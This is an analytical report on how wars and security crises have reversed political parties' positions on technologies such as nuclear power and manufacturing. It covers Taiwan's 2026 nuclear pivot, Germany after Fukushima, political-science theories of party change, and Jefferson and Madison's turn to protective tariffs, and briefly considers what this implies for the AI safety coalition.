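# How wars and security crises have reversed political positions on industry, nuclear technology, computing and AI

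## What counts as a security shock and as a political reversal

Political parties and movements sometimes oppose a powerful technology for decades and then take it up after a war, a defeat or a rival's advance. In Taiwan, for example, the ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) had pledged since its founding in 1986 to end nuclear power, and the island's last reactor shut down on 17 May 2025. Ten months later, while the US-Israeli war on Iran was cutting gas shipments, President Lai Ching-te announced steps that could restart two closed plants. By the end of August 2026, the state utility's gas costs were more than NT$70 billion (about US$2 billion) above their prewar level, according to *Taiwan industry seeks nuclear restart and utility relief amid energy costs boom* (Liu, 2026).

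Lai's reasons for the party's change of position were mixed, so the war may not fully explain it. *'Non-nuclear' homeland revisited*, Chao's feature for Taiwan's Central News Agency, lists growing geopolitical risk alongside electricity demand from AI and the European Union's carbon charge on imports. It is similarly unclear how far security shocks caused older reversals on other transformative technologies, meaning technologies such as factory industry, nuclear fission, computing or AI that change the economy and military power of whole societies. This uncertainty also matters for the AI safety coalition, the researchers, campaigners, companies, voters and politicians of several parties who now support limits on advanced AI to prevent severe harm. The coalition has not yet been through a major war or a rival's sudden breakthrough, and past reversals are some of the best evidence on how it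 might respond.

### The terms

A security shock is a sudden event, such as a war, a defeat, a blockade or a rival's weapons test, that makes people think their country is less safe than they had believed. A decades-long rivalry is not a shock, but a sudden event during it can be. Because the definition depends on what people believe, a weapons test that barely changes the military balance can still be a shock if it frightens them.

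A coalition here means groups with different interests that act together on an issue, whether inside one party or across several. Taiwan's anti-nuclear camp was one example. Environmental groups wanted the reactors gone, while for the DPP, opposing them was also a way to challenge the development model of the authoritarian Kuomintang government, according to the Global Taiwan Institute's *From “Nuclear-Free Homeland” to Pragmatic Pivot* (2026). A shock can change one partner's position but not the other's. That is roughly what happened in 2026, when environmental groups attacked Lai's announcement and his party mostly did not.

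A reversal happens when a party or movement adopts a policy it had opposed, both in its stated position and in its votes or decisions. By that standard, Taiwan's reversal is unfinished. World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026) reports that after voters backed nuclear power in a referendum on 28 November 2026, the Cabinet responded by promising faster growth in renewable energy. A party can reverse by conversion, when the same people change their minds, or by replacement, when different people take over.

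### Four things that resemble a reversal

German nuclear policy has changed direction many times, which helps distinguish real reversals from changes that only resemble them. A government of Social Democrats (SPD) and Greens passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power. A government of Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) and Free Democrats (FDP) extended the reactors' lives in December 2010, then cancelled the extension in summer 2011, after the accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. The last three reactors closed in April 2023.

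In a split, some members of a party change sides while the rest do not. From outside this can look like a reversal, especially if the members who moved lead the party. The best check is a roll-call vote, in which the legislature records each member's choice by name. Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, held one on the nuclear phase-out on 30 June 2011, and its *Endgültiges Ergebnis der Namentlichen Abstimmung Nr. 1* (2011) lists every member. The bill passed by 513 votes to 79. Of the 237 CDU/CSU members, 224 voted for it and five against, and the FDP voted for it by 89 to two, so neither group came close to splitting.

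Roll calls do not record reasons, though, and members who want to leave nuclear power can still vote against an exit bill. All 70 votes from the Left party went against the bill, yet that same year the risk researcher Ortwin Renn counted every party in the Bundestag as agreed on leaving nuclear power (Renn (2011), in *Wissen und Moral*).

A temporary exception suspends a policy without giving it up. In November 2022, with gas short after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the German government proposed to let the last three reactors run past their closing date of 31 December. The bill set a new limit of 15 April 2023 and ruled out buying new fuel rods, according to *Befristeter Weiterbetrieb geplant* (2022), a report by the German solar energy society DGS. The fuel rod clause is stronger evidence of a temporary exception than the new date, because a government that was changing its mind about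 nuclear power would have ordered fuel.

Silence is harder to interpret. According to a commentary from DW, Germany's international broadcaster, CDU leaders avoided talking about their promise on nuclear power around the 2009 election unless someone forced them to. An observer might have guessed that the party was dropping the promise, but the following year it voted to extend the reactors' lives. In Taiwan, Chao notes, DPP politicians who had harshly criticized the opposition for proposing restarts said little when their own president did the same. Their silence may turn out to be the first stage of a reversal, but it doesn't count as one until they vote or decide something.

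Policy can also change because the leaders change. German policy moved towards nuclear power in 2010 because other parties had won office, and no party had changed its view. The distinction is less clear when leaders change within one party. If both the party's statements and its votes shift under new leaders to support a policy it used to oppose, the party has reversed by replacement. That counts as a reversal, but it is weak evidence that the shock persuaded anybody, since the new leaders may have held their views all along. It therefore matters who held office before and after the shock.

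### Germany after Fukushima

Four questions apply to every case that follows:

1. What was the position before?
2. Did the change follow the shock?
3. What else could explain it?
4. How long did it last?

Germany in 2011 is a good test of these definitions because the record is unusually full and the event does not fit the definition of a security shock very well.

Angela Merkel, the CDU chancellor, said in 2006 that she would always find it absurd to close safe reactors that emit no carbon dioxide, a remark DW quotes. In October 2010 her majority voted 308 to 289 to extend the lives of 17 reactors by an average of 12 years, according to UPI's *German MPs green light nuclear revival* (2010). The 2010 plan still accepted an eventual exit. It treated nuclear power as a "bridging technology" and kept the ban on new plants, according to BASE's *After Fukushima*, a chronology by the federal office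 for nuclear waste safety. Merkel's government therefore moved from a late exit to an early one, and the 2011 law largely restored the limits of 2002. This was a smaller change than the word "U-turn" suggests, but it meets the definition of a reversal because the governing parties voted in June for something they had voted down in October.

The earthquake and tsunami struck Japan on 11 March 2011, and three days later the German government announced a three-month moratorium that took the country's seven oldest reactors offline. The same Bundestag, elected in 2009, held both the October 2010 and June 2011 votes, and the same chancellor led the government throughout, so this counts as conversion.

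Merkel explained her reversal on nuclear power to the Bundestag on 9 June. Every reactor carries residual risk, the small chance of a disaster that remains after all precautions. Merkel (2011), in *Der Weg zur Energie der Zukunft*, said that she had accepted this risk because she was convinced that the disaster would not in practice happen in a high-technology country with high safety standards, but it had then happened in Japan. She said everyone knew that no similar earthquake or tsunami would hit Germany, but argued that the probability estimates on which politicians relied had turned out to be unreliable. This is a decent argument, and it doesn't require German reactors to have become any more dangerous. According to BASE, the stress tests that followed found them highly robust. The ethics commission that advised the government wrote, in a passage Renn quotes, that Fukushima had changed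 the perception of the risks but not the risks themselves.

The obvious rival explanation for Merkel's reversal on nuclear power is that she wanted to avoid losing votes. State elections were weeks away, and The Local reported at the time that the change exposed her to charges of pandering, which she denied. *Avoiding vote loss by changing policy positions* (Meyer and Schoen, 2015) used online surveys in which people placed themselves on a scale from −5 (shut all plants immediately) to +5 (build more). CDU/CSU supporters averaged +1.46 in the summer of 2010 and −1.34 in the days after the Fukushima accident, a larger shift than among any other party's supporters. The paper estimated that between nine and 14 percent of CDU/CSU supporters would have deserted the party if they had still perceived its position as they did in 2010. That amounts to one or two percent of all vote intentions.

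The switch won over few new voters, because most people did not find it credible (72 percent of respondents in May). About 60 percent of CDU/CSU supporters did, however, and they were the voters the party stood to lose. Even so, the CDU lost the premiership of Baden-Württemberg, a conservative stronghold, to the Greens that spring.

This does not prove an electoral motive. The first survey wave with usable answers ran from 14 to 19 March, starting on the day of the moratorium, and included only 92 CDU/CSU supporters. The theory requires that voters pushed Merkel, but some of these supporters may have been following her. Meyer and Schoen also say that they cannot determine whether the leaders acted strategically. The surveys do support the claim that the accident triggered the change, because CDU/CSU supporters had not been steadily turning against nuclear power in the two years before it.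 The accident probably influenced Merkel both directly and through her voters, but this remains open. Not every government changed its position after the accident. France and Britain still count nuclear power as a tool against climate change, according to DW's *Fukushima triggered Germany's nuclear phaseout*. Part of the difference may be that Germany had a strong Green party ready to win the votes of worried conservatives.

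A party can abandon a position while the policy it enacted stays in place. Energy companies sued over Germany's nuclear phase-out and eventually won €2.4 billion in damages, but the reactors closed. Support for the phase-out within the CDU proved less durable. Friedrich Merz, the current CDU chancellor, who did not sit in the Bundestag in 2011, has called it a "serious strategic mistake", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Germany rethinks nuclear phaseout*. In March 2026 he nevertheless said that undoing it was impossible. DW's *Germany won't return to nuclear power, chancellor says* (2026) explains that his Social Democratic partners refuse, and that the only other majority would need the votes of the far-right Alternative for Germany, with which he will not work.

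Fukushima arguably fits the wording of the definition of a security shock, because it was sudden and left many Germans feeling less safe than they had believed they were. But it doesn't fit the definition's examples, since nobody attacked or threatened Germany and no rival gained anything from the accident. The examples are the better guide, so the term here covers only dangers that come from other states or armed groups. Political scientists have a broader term, the focusing event, which Meyer and Schoen apply to sudden disasters that draw heavy media coverage and can shift opinion on a policy. A security shock is best thought of as one kind of focusing event.

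Fukushima is more useful as a comparison if it is not counted as a security shock. A governing party reversed its position within days of the accident, almost without dissent, and no enemy was involved. So when a party in a later case changes course just as fast after a rival's weapons test, the speed alone does not show that fear of the rival caused the change.

### Shocks that show a lack and shocks that show a danger

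The Fukushima accident pushed Germany away from nuclear power, while the war on Iran pushed Taiwan towards it. This suggests a distinction used throughout this report. A shock that shows a lack is a crisis that people take as proof that their country needs more of a technology, while a shock that shows a danger is one they take as proof that the technology itself needs restraint. The distinction is this report's own, not taken from the research literature.

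Ursula von der Leyen's change of position on nuclear power involved both a security shock and a political reversal. The Bundestag record shows that she voted for Germany's nuclear phase-out in June 2011. *EU chief* (Crellin, 2026) reports that in March 2026, as president of the European Commission, she called Europe's turn away from nuclear power a "strategic mistake" that the Iran war had exposed.

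The labels depend on how an event is interpreted, however, and one event can support both. In a speech in June 2011, Merkel used the Fukushima accident to justify closing eight reactors for good, and then to justify letting the network regulator keep one of them in reserve until the spring of 2013. She argued that a national blackout was extremely unlikely, but that Fukushima had just shown that extremely unlikely things happen.

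People who agree that a crisis shows their country lacks something can still disagree about what it lacks. When Lai moved to restart Taiwan's reactors, the research director of the Taiwan Climate Action Network replied, according to Chao, that the island would gain more from renewables and from raising its gas storage from 11 days' supply to 24. Whether a shock showed a lack or a danger therefore has to be judged from what politicians and campaigners said at the time, and they often said it showed both.

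## Theories of why wars and threats move parties

Political scientists disagree about why a war or a threat might change a party's position. Some attribute the change mainly to the event itself, while others emphasize the party leaders who respond to it or the groups that support those leaders. Most of the evidence comes from the United States and little of it concerns technology, so applying these theories to industry, nuclear power or AI requires some inference.

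### Wars as a cause of party change

David Mayhew, a political scientist at Yale, made the broadest claim in *Wars and American Politics* (2005). He argued that scholars had neglected wars as causes in American political history, and considered five: the War of 1812, the war with Mexico, the Civil War and the two world wars. In his view, these wars led to lasting policies, created new "issue regimes" (sets of questions that dominate politics for years), and durably changed which voters supported which party and what the parties believed.

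A war can create a political issue. The war with Mexico brought the United States a huge territory, and the argument over slavery there dominated politics until the Civil War. A party can also change what it believes. After the War of 1812, the Republicans of 1815–16 adopted much of their Federalist opponents' economic program.

Robert Saldin, a political scientist who has developed Mayhew's argument, writes in *War, the American State, and Politics since 1898* that wars shift party ideologies by creating crises that need immediate attention and push older issues off the agenda.

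Saldin (2010) tested part of this in *World War I and the "System of 1896"*, using the 1920 presidential election, which the Republican Warren Harding won with about 60 percent of the vote. The usual account treated Harding's landslide as a return to normal after ten years in which the Democrats had held some or all of the power in Washington. Saldin sorted the topics in party platforms and speeches by whether they concerned the war, then counted the lines each one took up. Seven of the eight longest topics in the Democratic platform were at least partly about the war, as were 42 percent of Harding's speech accepting the nomination and 71 percent of his opponent's. Most of the 22 newspaper editorials he examined from the week of the election also pointed to the war and the League of Nations.

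This is decent evidence that the war dominated the campaign, but weaker evidence about why people voted as they did, because platforms and editorials don't record voters' reasons. It is evidence of a change of government, not of a reversal.

Saldin's *World War II and the Democratic Party's Ideological Shift* (2007) examines a change that comes closer to a reversal. The political scientist John Gerring had found that between 1948 and 1952 the Democrats moved from a populism of "the people versus the interests" to a program of civil rights, social welfare and inclusion. Gerring gave eight causes, including economic growth, the emergence of racial politics, the Cold War and television. Saldin replied that the Second World War was tied to all of them except television.

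That may be true, but it is very hard to test, because if a war can act through seven other causes, almost any change in the following decade will seem to confirm its influence. Saldin also notes that the United States was less than 220 years old and had fought "hot" wars in 40 of those years. He meant this as a reason to take wars seriously, but it also means that many changes in party positions would have come during or soon after a war by chance.

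The choice of wars matters too. Porter (1994), in *The Warfare State*, also named five wars that shaped American politics, but his list has the War of Independence and the Cold War where Mayhew's has the War of 1812 and the Mexican War. Mayhew considered only freestanding hot wars, so his evidence doesn't cover a rival's weapons test or most of the politics of nuclear weapons and computing, which took place during the Cold War.

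### Outside threats and rivalries at home

In *The Politics of Innovation* (2016), Mark Zachary Taylor, a political scientist at Georgia Tech, tries to explain why inventions come so much faster in some countries than in others. His answer is that countries innovate more when the threats they face from outside outweigh their rivalries at home, a condition he calls "creative insecurity".

According to a Georgia Tech summary of the book, innovation redistributes wealth and power, and the losers turn to politics. If nothing pushes back, they can often block or slow the change. An outside threat gives leaders a reason to override them, because new industries let a country make its own weapons, earn the foreign currency that pays for strategic imports, or replace those imports with domestic production.

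In the lecture slides *Why Are Some Countries Better at Science & Technology Than Others?*, Taylor tests this by comparing countries' innovation rates between 1975 and 1995 with the severity of their military disputes. Severity has five levels: no militarized action, a threat to use force, a display of force, the use of force, and war. Taylor measures innovation by patents, giving more weight to patents that later ones cite. Higher levels of threat went with higher rates of innovation, but the relationship was modest. The chart's scale stops at 0.35, and an ordinary correlation of that size would account for about 12 percent of the variation between countries.

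Taylor also placed 34 countries on a five-point scale, from those with mainly domestic tensions to those with mainly external threats, and compared their innovation rates from 1970 to 2010. This is a closer test of the theory, which concerns the balance between the two. But some of the signs Taylor uses to judge the balance are questionable. Frequent strikes and a recent civil war are reasonable signs of domestic tension, but Taylor also counts a military dictatorship that opposes science and technology, which is close to what the theory is supposed to explain.

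Even a strong correlation between threats and innovation would not show that any party had reversed its position. Patents record what inventors and firms did, and a country can produce many of them even if none of its parties ever opposed new technology. A comparison over twenty years also can't show whether a particular change came before or after a particular threat.

Other differences between countries could also explain the pattern. Taiwan, Israel and South Korea all faced hostile neighbors, but they also had close ties to the United States. Taylor's slides plot the number of doctorates that Taiwanese and South Korean students earned at American universities alongside their countries' innovation rates, but Taylor concludes only that international relationships "may indeed matter".

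Creative insecurity is still a useful hypothesis about reversals. It predicts that government leaders will move first, and towards the technology, and that opponents will lose influence for as long as the threat lasts. It explains much less about shocks that reveal a technology's dangers. In Taylor's theory, the losers resist a technology because it takes money or power from them. But many members of the AI safety coalition want limits because they fear that advanced AI could harm everyone, and a threat from a rival would not obviously make that fear less reasonable.

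### Party leaders and the groups they depend on

Mayhew and Taylor do not explain which people inside a party change their position, or why. David Karol, a political scientist at the University of Maryland, offers an answer in *Party Position Change in American Politics* (2009). He treats parties as coalitions of groups that care intensely about particular issues, and politicians as the managers of those coalitions. In his account, how a party changes depends on what is happening among those groups.

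Parties sometimes change position because a group allied with them has changed its preferences. Karol's chapter *Coalition Maintenance* gives the example of trade policy, on which groups tied to the parties changed their preferences and politicians followed. Politicians tend to value their allies, who mobilize voters and pay for campaigns, more than their old policies. A security shock could easily change what an ally wants. If a blockade raised energy prices, and industrial unions that had accepted the closure of nuclear plants now wanted to keep them, a party that depended on those unions would have a strong reason to change its position, whatever its leaders thought of nuclear power.

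Change is much slower when a party takes in a new group. A few politicians court the group, and its members begin to support the party, which encourages more politicians to court them. This can take decades, so a war might start the process but is unlikely to complete it.

Party leaders have the most freedom to change position on an issue when no organized group within the party has a strong stake in it. Karol's chapter *Coalition Expansion* gives the example of defense spending, which is also the closest of these issues to a security shock. Arms manufacturers have a stake in it, but Karol argues that the parties' positions shifted because leaders were trying to win voters in general, not because groups moved between the parties. Such changes can be rapid, and they can also be unstable because no group holds the party to its new position.

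Karol also disputes the common view that parties change position mainly when new politicians replace old ones. Edward Carmines and James Stimson, who studied how American parties divided over race, called turnover in Congress "the principal agent" of change. On this view, politicians rarely switch sides, because they fear looking unprincipled. *How Does Party Position Change Happen?* (Karol 2023) tested this on gay rights, where change was slow enough that replacement could plausibly explain it. Fewer than a tenth of House Democrats co-sponsored the main anti-discrimination bill in the late 1970s, while all Democrats in Congress now support gay rights. Karol found that sitting members who changed their positions contributed significantly to this shift.

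The same study suggests that public opinion alone is often too weak to move a party. In 2003–04, 13 states had one senator from each party, so both senators answered to the same voters. The Human Rights Campaign, a gay rights lobby, gave the median Democrat in those states a rating of 75 percent and the median Republican zero. Polls later showed that 55 percent of Republican voters supported same-sex marriage, but in December 2022 House Republicans voted against it by 169 to 39. Karol attributes this to religious conservatives in the Republican coalition, who cared more about the issue than the voters who disagreed with them.

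If the same is true of technology, a shock that frightens the public may not move a party whose organized supporters still oppose the technology. But gay rights were never an emergency, and a war may give leaders more room to overrule their allies than they have in peacetime. The speed of a reversal is also a clue to who changed. Replacing members usually takes several elections, so when a party reverses within months of a shock, either its members converted or new leaders took over.

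Hans Noel, a political scientist at Georgetown, argues that political commentators change their positions before politicians and groups do. In the 1950s, commentators were already dividing into liberal and conservative camps that cut across the two parties, and the parties later realigned to match. If he is right, a shock might matter mostly as an occasion for a party to adopt ideas that commentators had worked out years earlier.

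### Sabatier on outside shocks

In 1988 the political scientist Paul Sabatier proposed the advocacy coalition framework, which concerns policy areas more than parties. He used the term "policy subsystem" for the officials, legislators, lobbyists, researchers and journalists who work on a subject for many years. Within a subsystem, people with similar beliefs form advocacy coalitions and work together, often for a decade or more. Sabatier's use of "coalition" is narrower than the usual one because it requires shared beliefs. The AI safety coalition, whose members want limits on AI for quite different reasons, may be several coalitions in his sense.

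Sabatier divided beliefs into three layers. Deep core beliefs are basic values, such as how much freedom to give up for security. Policy core beliefs apply those values to a subject, for example that nuclear power is too dangerous to use. Secondary beliefs cover details, such as when a reactor should close. People revise secondary beliefs fairly readily, policy core beliefs seldom, and deep core beliefs almost never. Germany's brief extension of its last reactors in 2022 changed a detail but not the policy core.

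Rival coalitions rarely persuade each other, so Sabatier expected major policy change to require a shock from outside the subsystem, such as a recession, a change of government or a swing in public opinion. A war can cause all of these. The shock gives one coalition more money, public support or access to officials, and weakens its opponents. The shock is not enough by itself, because the coalition that benefits still has to use it. In later versions of the framework, Sabatier and Christopher Weible added shocks from inside the subsystem, which can make the dominant coalition doubt its beliefs.

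Fukushima was an internal shock to nuclear policy, and the Iran war was an external one. The framework suggests that an accident would change more minds, while a war would give more power to people who already wanted reactors. Merkel's explanation of why she had stopped accepting the risk fits this well, but Taiwan fits less well because its president, from the anti-nuclear party, announced the change himself.

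The framework's main weakness is that governments almost always face some outside event, so researchers who begin with a major policy change and look backwards will usually find a shock to explain it. Cases in which policy stayed the same after a shock are therefore at least as informative. Party politics also complicates the framework. Karol notes that once an issue becomes partisan enough, an advocacy coalition's influence may depend on how strong one party is.

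### Leaders who declare a threat

Ole Wæver, Barry Buzan and their colleagues in Copenhagen developed securitization theory in the 1990s to explain how an issue comes to count as a matter of security. They argued that calling something a security issue is itself a political act. A leader claims that something threatens the survival of the state, or of something else people value, and asks for measures that normal politics would not allow, such as secrecy or emergency powers. The issue stays in ordinary politics unless the audience accepts the claim.

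By this account, a weapons test or a blockade cannot reverse a party's position unless someone persuades others that it is a threat that calls for a new policy. People therefore see a shock as evidence of a lack if the leader names the rival as the threat, and of a danger if the leader names the technology. AI safety campaigners already name the technology when they warn that advanced AI could end human life. After a rival's breakthrough, they would have to compete for the same audience with politicians who named the rival as the greater danger.

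Research on wartime politics gives some support to the idea that leaders shape these reactions. Berinsky's *In Time of War* studied American opinion from the Second World War onwards and concluded that citizens respond much more to what political leaders say about events than to the events themselves. Howell, Jackman and Rogowski's *The Wartime President* found that war strengthens presidents when it leads the public and Congress to put national concerns ahead of local ones. Neither finding is about technology, and both come from the United States, where the president is unusually prominent in wartime.

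Critics such as Thierry Balzacq have argued that the original theory paid too little attention to the audience. It is often hard to tell whether an audience has accepted a claim. If the only evidence of acceptance is that the legislature passed the measures, acceptance can't also explain why they passed. A good test would need separate evidence that listeners were persuaded, such as surveys, private letters or the votes of members who had previously disagreed.

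### Wars that speed up changes already under way

A war can appear to cause a reversal that was coming anyway. Saldin accepts much of this. In a review for the Independent Institute, Michael Munger, an economist and political scientist at Duke University, writes that Saldin's book concludes that government sometimes shrinks again after a war and sometimes stays larger, but that war "always acts as an accelerant" of changes that had already begun.

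The First World War, for example, probably affected the date when women won the vote across the United States much more than the eventual result. The Nineteenth Amendment became part of the Constitution in August 1920, less than two years after the war ended, and Saldin credits the war with part of that success. But eleven states, most of them in the West, had already given women full voting rights before the country entered the war.

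This criticism makes a party's record before the shock important. If its votes and statements were already moving toward the new position, the shock may have brought the reversal forward by a few years, but if they were steady or moving the other way, the shock explains more of the reversal. The war may only have hastened Taiwan's change, since Lai had other reasons for it. Reversals that wars speed up should last longer than those wars cause, because the original pressure remains after the crisis ends.

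"Always" is too strong, though. The sharp turn among CDU/CSU supporters after Fukushima shows that a sudden event, even one that is not a war, can do more than hasten a trend. The economist Robert Higgs had grouped wars with depressions and civil unrest as crises that enlarge government, and Munger complains that Saldin never properly explains why wars should be treated separately. If any sufficiently frightening event can move a party, a reversal after a war may have little to do with fear of an enemy.

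### What the theories predict

None of these scholars set out to predict how parties that oppose a transformative technology would react to a security shock, so the table extends their arguments to that case. One reversal can fit several of the theories, and the order of events is often the best way to tell them apart. If party leaders change course before any allied group asks them to, that supports both securitization theory and Karol's account of leaders seeking new voters. If unions or business groups move first, Karol's account of old allies making new demands fits better.

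| Theory | Who moves first | In which direction | Does the change last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wars reshape parties (Mayhew) | No fixed order; the war forces all parties to respond | Either | Usually, after a major war |
| Creative insecurity (Taylor) | Government leaders | Towards the technology | While outside threats outweigh rivalries at home |
| Allied groups change their demands (Karol) | The groups, then the politicians who depend on them | Wherever the groups' interests now lie | Yes, while the groups keep their new preferences |
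| No organized group has a strong stake (Karol) | Party leaders | Wherever leaders expect to gain voters | Often not |
| Advocacy coalitions (Sabatier) | The coalition that the shock strengthens | Towards what that coalition already wanted | Yes for core policy, often not for details |
| Securitization (Wæver and Buzan) | Leaders who declare a threat | Towards the technology if they name a rival, towards restraint if they name the technology | While the audience accepts the claim |
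| Wars as accelerants (Saldin) | People who already wanted the change | The direction of the earlier trend | Usually, because the earlier pressure remains |

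## Letters and votes on American manufacturing, 1785–1833

The Jeffersonian Republicans are a good test of these theories because their letters and votes on manufacturing cover almost fifty years. Thomas Jefferson and James Madison led the party, which is unrelated to today's Republicans, against Alexander Hamilton's Federalists. In the 1790s it distrusted factories, national banks and a strong federal government. In April 1816, about a year after the War of 1812 against Britain ended, Madison signed the first American tariff designed mainly to protect domestic manufacturers from imports. Mayhew counted this change of program among the effects of the war. Jefferson's letters suggest that some of the change came earlier, and the votes show that support for the new program had collapsed in the South by 1820.

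### The case against workshops

In his *Notes on the State of Virginia*, published in 1785, Jefferson urged Americans to keep farming and "let our work-shops remain in Europe". His case was partly economic, since the country had more land than it could cultivate, but it was also political. In Query XIX, the chapter on manufactures, he admitted that carrying goods across the Atlantic would cost money, but argued that Americans would make up the loss in "happiness and permanence of government". The mobs of great cities, he wrote, helped good government about as much as sores help the body.

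Madison's opposition was milder. In the First Congress, in 1789, he called himself a friend of "a very free system of commerce" but allowed exceptions, including one for industries needed for national defense. He doubted that this exception would matter much, because he expected that in an emergency the United States could get supplies from abroad "as readily as any other nation whatsoever" (Douglas Irwin, *Trade Policy for the New Nation, 1789–1815*, 2017), but the War of 1812 proved him wrong.

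Madison and Jefferson prepared to fight the *Report on Manufactures* that Hamilton, as Treasury secretary, sent Congress in December 1791. Hamilton wanted modest increases in import duties, and "bounties", or subsidies, for a few industries. Madison and Jefferson objected mainly to the bounties, which Hamilton had justified by Congress's power to tax and spend for the "general welfare". Madison feared that if this power covered anything Congress thought useful, the Constitution would no longer limit the federal government.

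Jefferson's party objected less to tariffs than to subsidies and large factories. Irwin (2003), in *The Aftermath of Hamilton's "Report on Manufactures"*, notes that Jefferson's private memo on bounties from February 1792 treated import duties as the main way to promote manufactures. Congress adopted nearly all of Hamilton's tariff proposals that spring, although southern members voted 13 to 7 against them. The party's later reversal was therefore somewhat smaller than it looks, since the law it passed in 1816 was a tariff.

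### The embargo and Jefferson's letters

Britain and France went back to war in 1803, and each seized American ships to keep goods from the other. Britain also forced as many as ten thousand American citizens to serve in its navy. In June 1807 a British warship fired on the American frigate *Chesapeake* off Virginia, killed several sailors and took four men as deserters.

Jefferson, by then president, wanted to punish Britain without going to war. His embargo barred American ships from sailing to foreign ports, and he hoped Britain would give way once it ran short of American goods. The House passed it in December 1807 by 82 votes to 45. Republicans voted 82 to 19 in favor, and all 26 Federalists who voted opposed it. Exports of American produce fell by more than 80 percent in a year, and Irwin puts the total cost at about 5 percent of national income. Britain bought from other countries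 and sold more to Latin America. By February 1809, 59 of the 92 Republicans voting wanted to end the embargo, and Congress replaced it with a ban on trade with only Britain and France.

The embargo unintentionally promoted industry because Americans who could no longer buy British cloth had to make their own. The country had about 15 cotton mills before the embargo and 87 in 1809.

Jefferson's letters show him changing his mind about manufacturing. In January 1809, with the embargo still in force, he wrote to Thomas Leiper that American prosperity depended on a balance between agriculture, manufactures and commerce. In April, a month after leaving office, he told James Jay that this balance had become essential to independence, though the country should make only enough for its own use "and no more" (*The Correspondence of Thomas Jefferson*). He still mostly meant spinning and weaving at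 home. Before the War of 1812, he expected companies making fine goods in the towns to have little success (*Extract from Thomas Jefferson to Pierre Samuel Du Pont de Nemours*). In January 1813, he told the mapmaker John Melish that he had not formerly been an advocate for "great manufactories", but that other considerations had settled his doubts.

Jefferson gave his fullest explanation of his change of position in *To Benjamin Austin Monticello, January 9, 1816*. Austin, a Boston Republican, had told him that people who wanted to keep relying on English manufactures were quoting his old views. Jefferson replied that the facts had changed. In 1785 the seas had been open, and other nations had every reason to value the custom of a country that bought their finished goods. Farming also seemed the better use of labor, since a grain of wheat returns twenty to fifty grains, while a weaver turns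 pounds of flax into pennyweights of lace. Then Britain and France closed the ocean and took a thousand American ships. A country that could not make its own goods would now have to do without them "at the will of a foreign nation". He concluded that "we must now place the manufacturer by the side of the agriculturist", and promised to buy American goods regardless of price.

The letter is good evidence that a security shock changed Jefferson's mind, but the shock was mostly the seizures and trade bans that came before the War of 1812, not the war itself. Those were the injuries he listed, and this fits the dates of his earlier letters. He was also defending himself against a charge of inconsistency, which gave him a reason to present the change as forced on him by events.

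Jefferson now described the question of 1785 as whether farming or manufacturing added more to national wealth, and he didn't mention the mobs of great cities. The closing of the seas had undercut his economic argument but not his political one, since factory towns would be just as bad for a republic whether or not Britain seized American ships. He may have stopped worrying about them, or he may have decided that dependence on Britain was worse. His letter suggests the second, because he wrote that the old question of farms or factories would return once the country could meet its own demand.

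### Madison's program and the Tariff of 1816

Jefferson's letters show that he had changed his position by 1816, but he was a private citizen by then. The change in policy came from Madison, who had led the country into war in June 1812. *This Too Shall Pass* (Nivola 2013) describes how the Republicans fought the war with a tiny navy, state militias, too little tax revenue and no national bank. British troops occupied part of Maine and burned much of Washington. Madison's Treasury secretary, Alexander Dallas, reminded Congress afterwards that the war had also cut the country off almost completely from foreign weapons, munitions and clothing. He warned that if Congress let the new wartime industries die, they would be even harder to rebuild in the next emergency.

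In his annual message of 5 December 1815, excerpted in a history textbook as *James Madison Asks Congress to Support Internal Improvements, 1815*, Madison asked for adequate military strength, a national bank, direct taxes, a protective tariff, a system of roads and canals, and a national university. Nivola calls this an about-face, and most of the list could have come from Hamilton. On the tariff, though, Madison reasoned much as he had in 1789. He still thought that individuals generally knew best how to use their labor and money, with some exceptions, but he now thought manufacturing deserved to be one of them. He argued that a country well suited to manufacturing might go without it for a long time because so many conditions had to come together to start it. In his view, the war had started it in the United States, and moderate protection could keep it going.

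The reversal on a national bank is arguably clearer than the one on the tariff. The first Bank of the United States, which Hamilton had created, closed in 1811 under Madison's administration. The government then had to finance the War of 1812 without a national bank, and in 1816 Congress chartered a second.

Dallas proposed a duty of 33⅓ percent on cotton cloth. William Lowndes of South Carolina, who chaired the House committee, introduced a bill that lowered it to 25 percent, falling to 20 percent in 1819. The House passed the bill on 8 April 1816 by 88 votes to 54 (Voteview, *14th Congress > House > Vote 60*). Irwin (2017), in *Sectional Conflict and Crisis, 1816–1833*, reports that the Mid-Atlantic states, with their iron and glass works, strongly supported the bill, as did most New England members. The South split, with slightly more members against than for.

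Irwin breaks down the embargo votes by party but not this vote, so it's hard to say how many Republicans refused to follow Madison. But Madison asked for the law and signed it, a Republican from South Carolina drafted it, and a Republican House passed it. This meets the definition of a reversal for the party as a whole. Madison had changed his own position. Some of the new votes in Congress may have come from new members rather than from members who changed their minds, because the Congress that met in late 1811 had brought in a younger generation of Republicans who wanted war with Britain. These "War Hawks" included Henry Clay of Kentucky and John Calhoun of South Carolina.

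Calhoun said he supported the bill because protection was "connected with the security of the country". Irwin concludes that the bill could not have passed without southern votes, and that fear of another war with Britain was decisive in winning them. The tariff cost southern planters money because they exported cotton and tobacco and bought imported goods, so it is hard to see why they would have voted for it without some such fear.

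Their economic interests still shaped the details, however. Southern members tried and failed to cut the textile duties to 20 percent. The Massachusetts mill owner Francis Cabot Lowell persuaded Lowndes and Calhoun to support a minimum duty of 6¼ cents a yard on cotton cloth, which was very heavy on cheap cloth and light on expensive cloth. It shut out cheap Indian fabric, which contained no American cotton, and let in the better British cloth, which did. Many southerners accepted protection because of the security argument, but they accepted this version of it because of the cotton trade.

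### Randolph and the Federalists

John Randolph of Virginia led the Republicans who kept to the party's old principles. He had opposed the trade restrictions before the war, and he called the war itself "a scuffle and scramble for plunder". In 1816 he asked his fellow planters whether they would agree to pay a tax so that somebody else could work in a shoemaker's shop. He said he could sell his cotton and buy better and cheaper clothing from Dacca. Randolph had lived through the same blockade as Calhoun and Madison, but he thought the cost of protection to farmers mattered more than the danger of depending on foreign suppliers. His group was small in 1816, but four years later every southern senator who voted on the tariff took his side.

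The Federalists were right about more of the war than Randolph's Republican colleagues, but they fared worse. Between 1806 and 1812 they voted almost unanimously against every trade restriction, and then against the war. They warned that the country was unprepared and that fighting Britain would not raise the price of American crops. Nivola judges that their skepticism was sound when the war began. The country nearly lost, and the government ran out of money.

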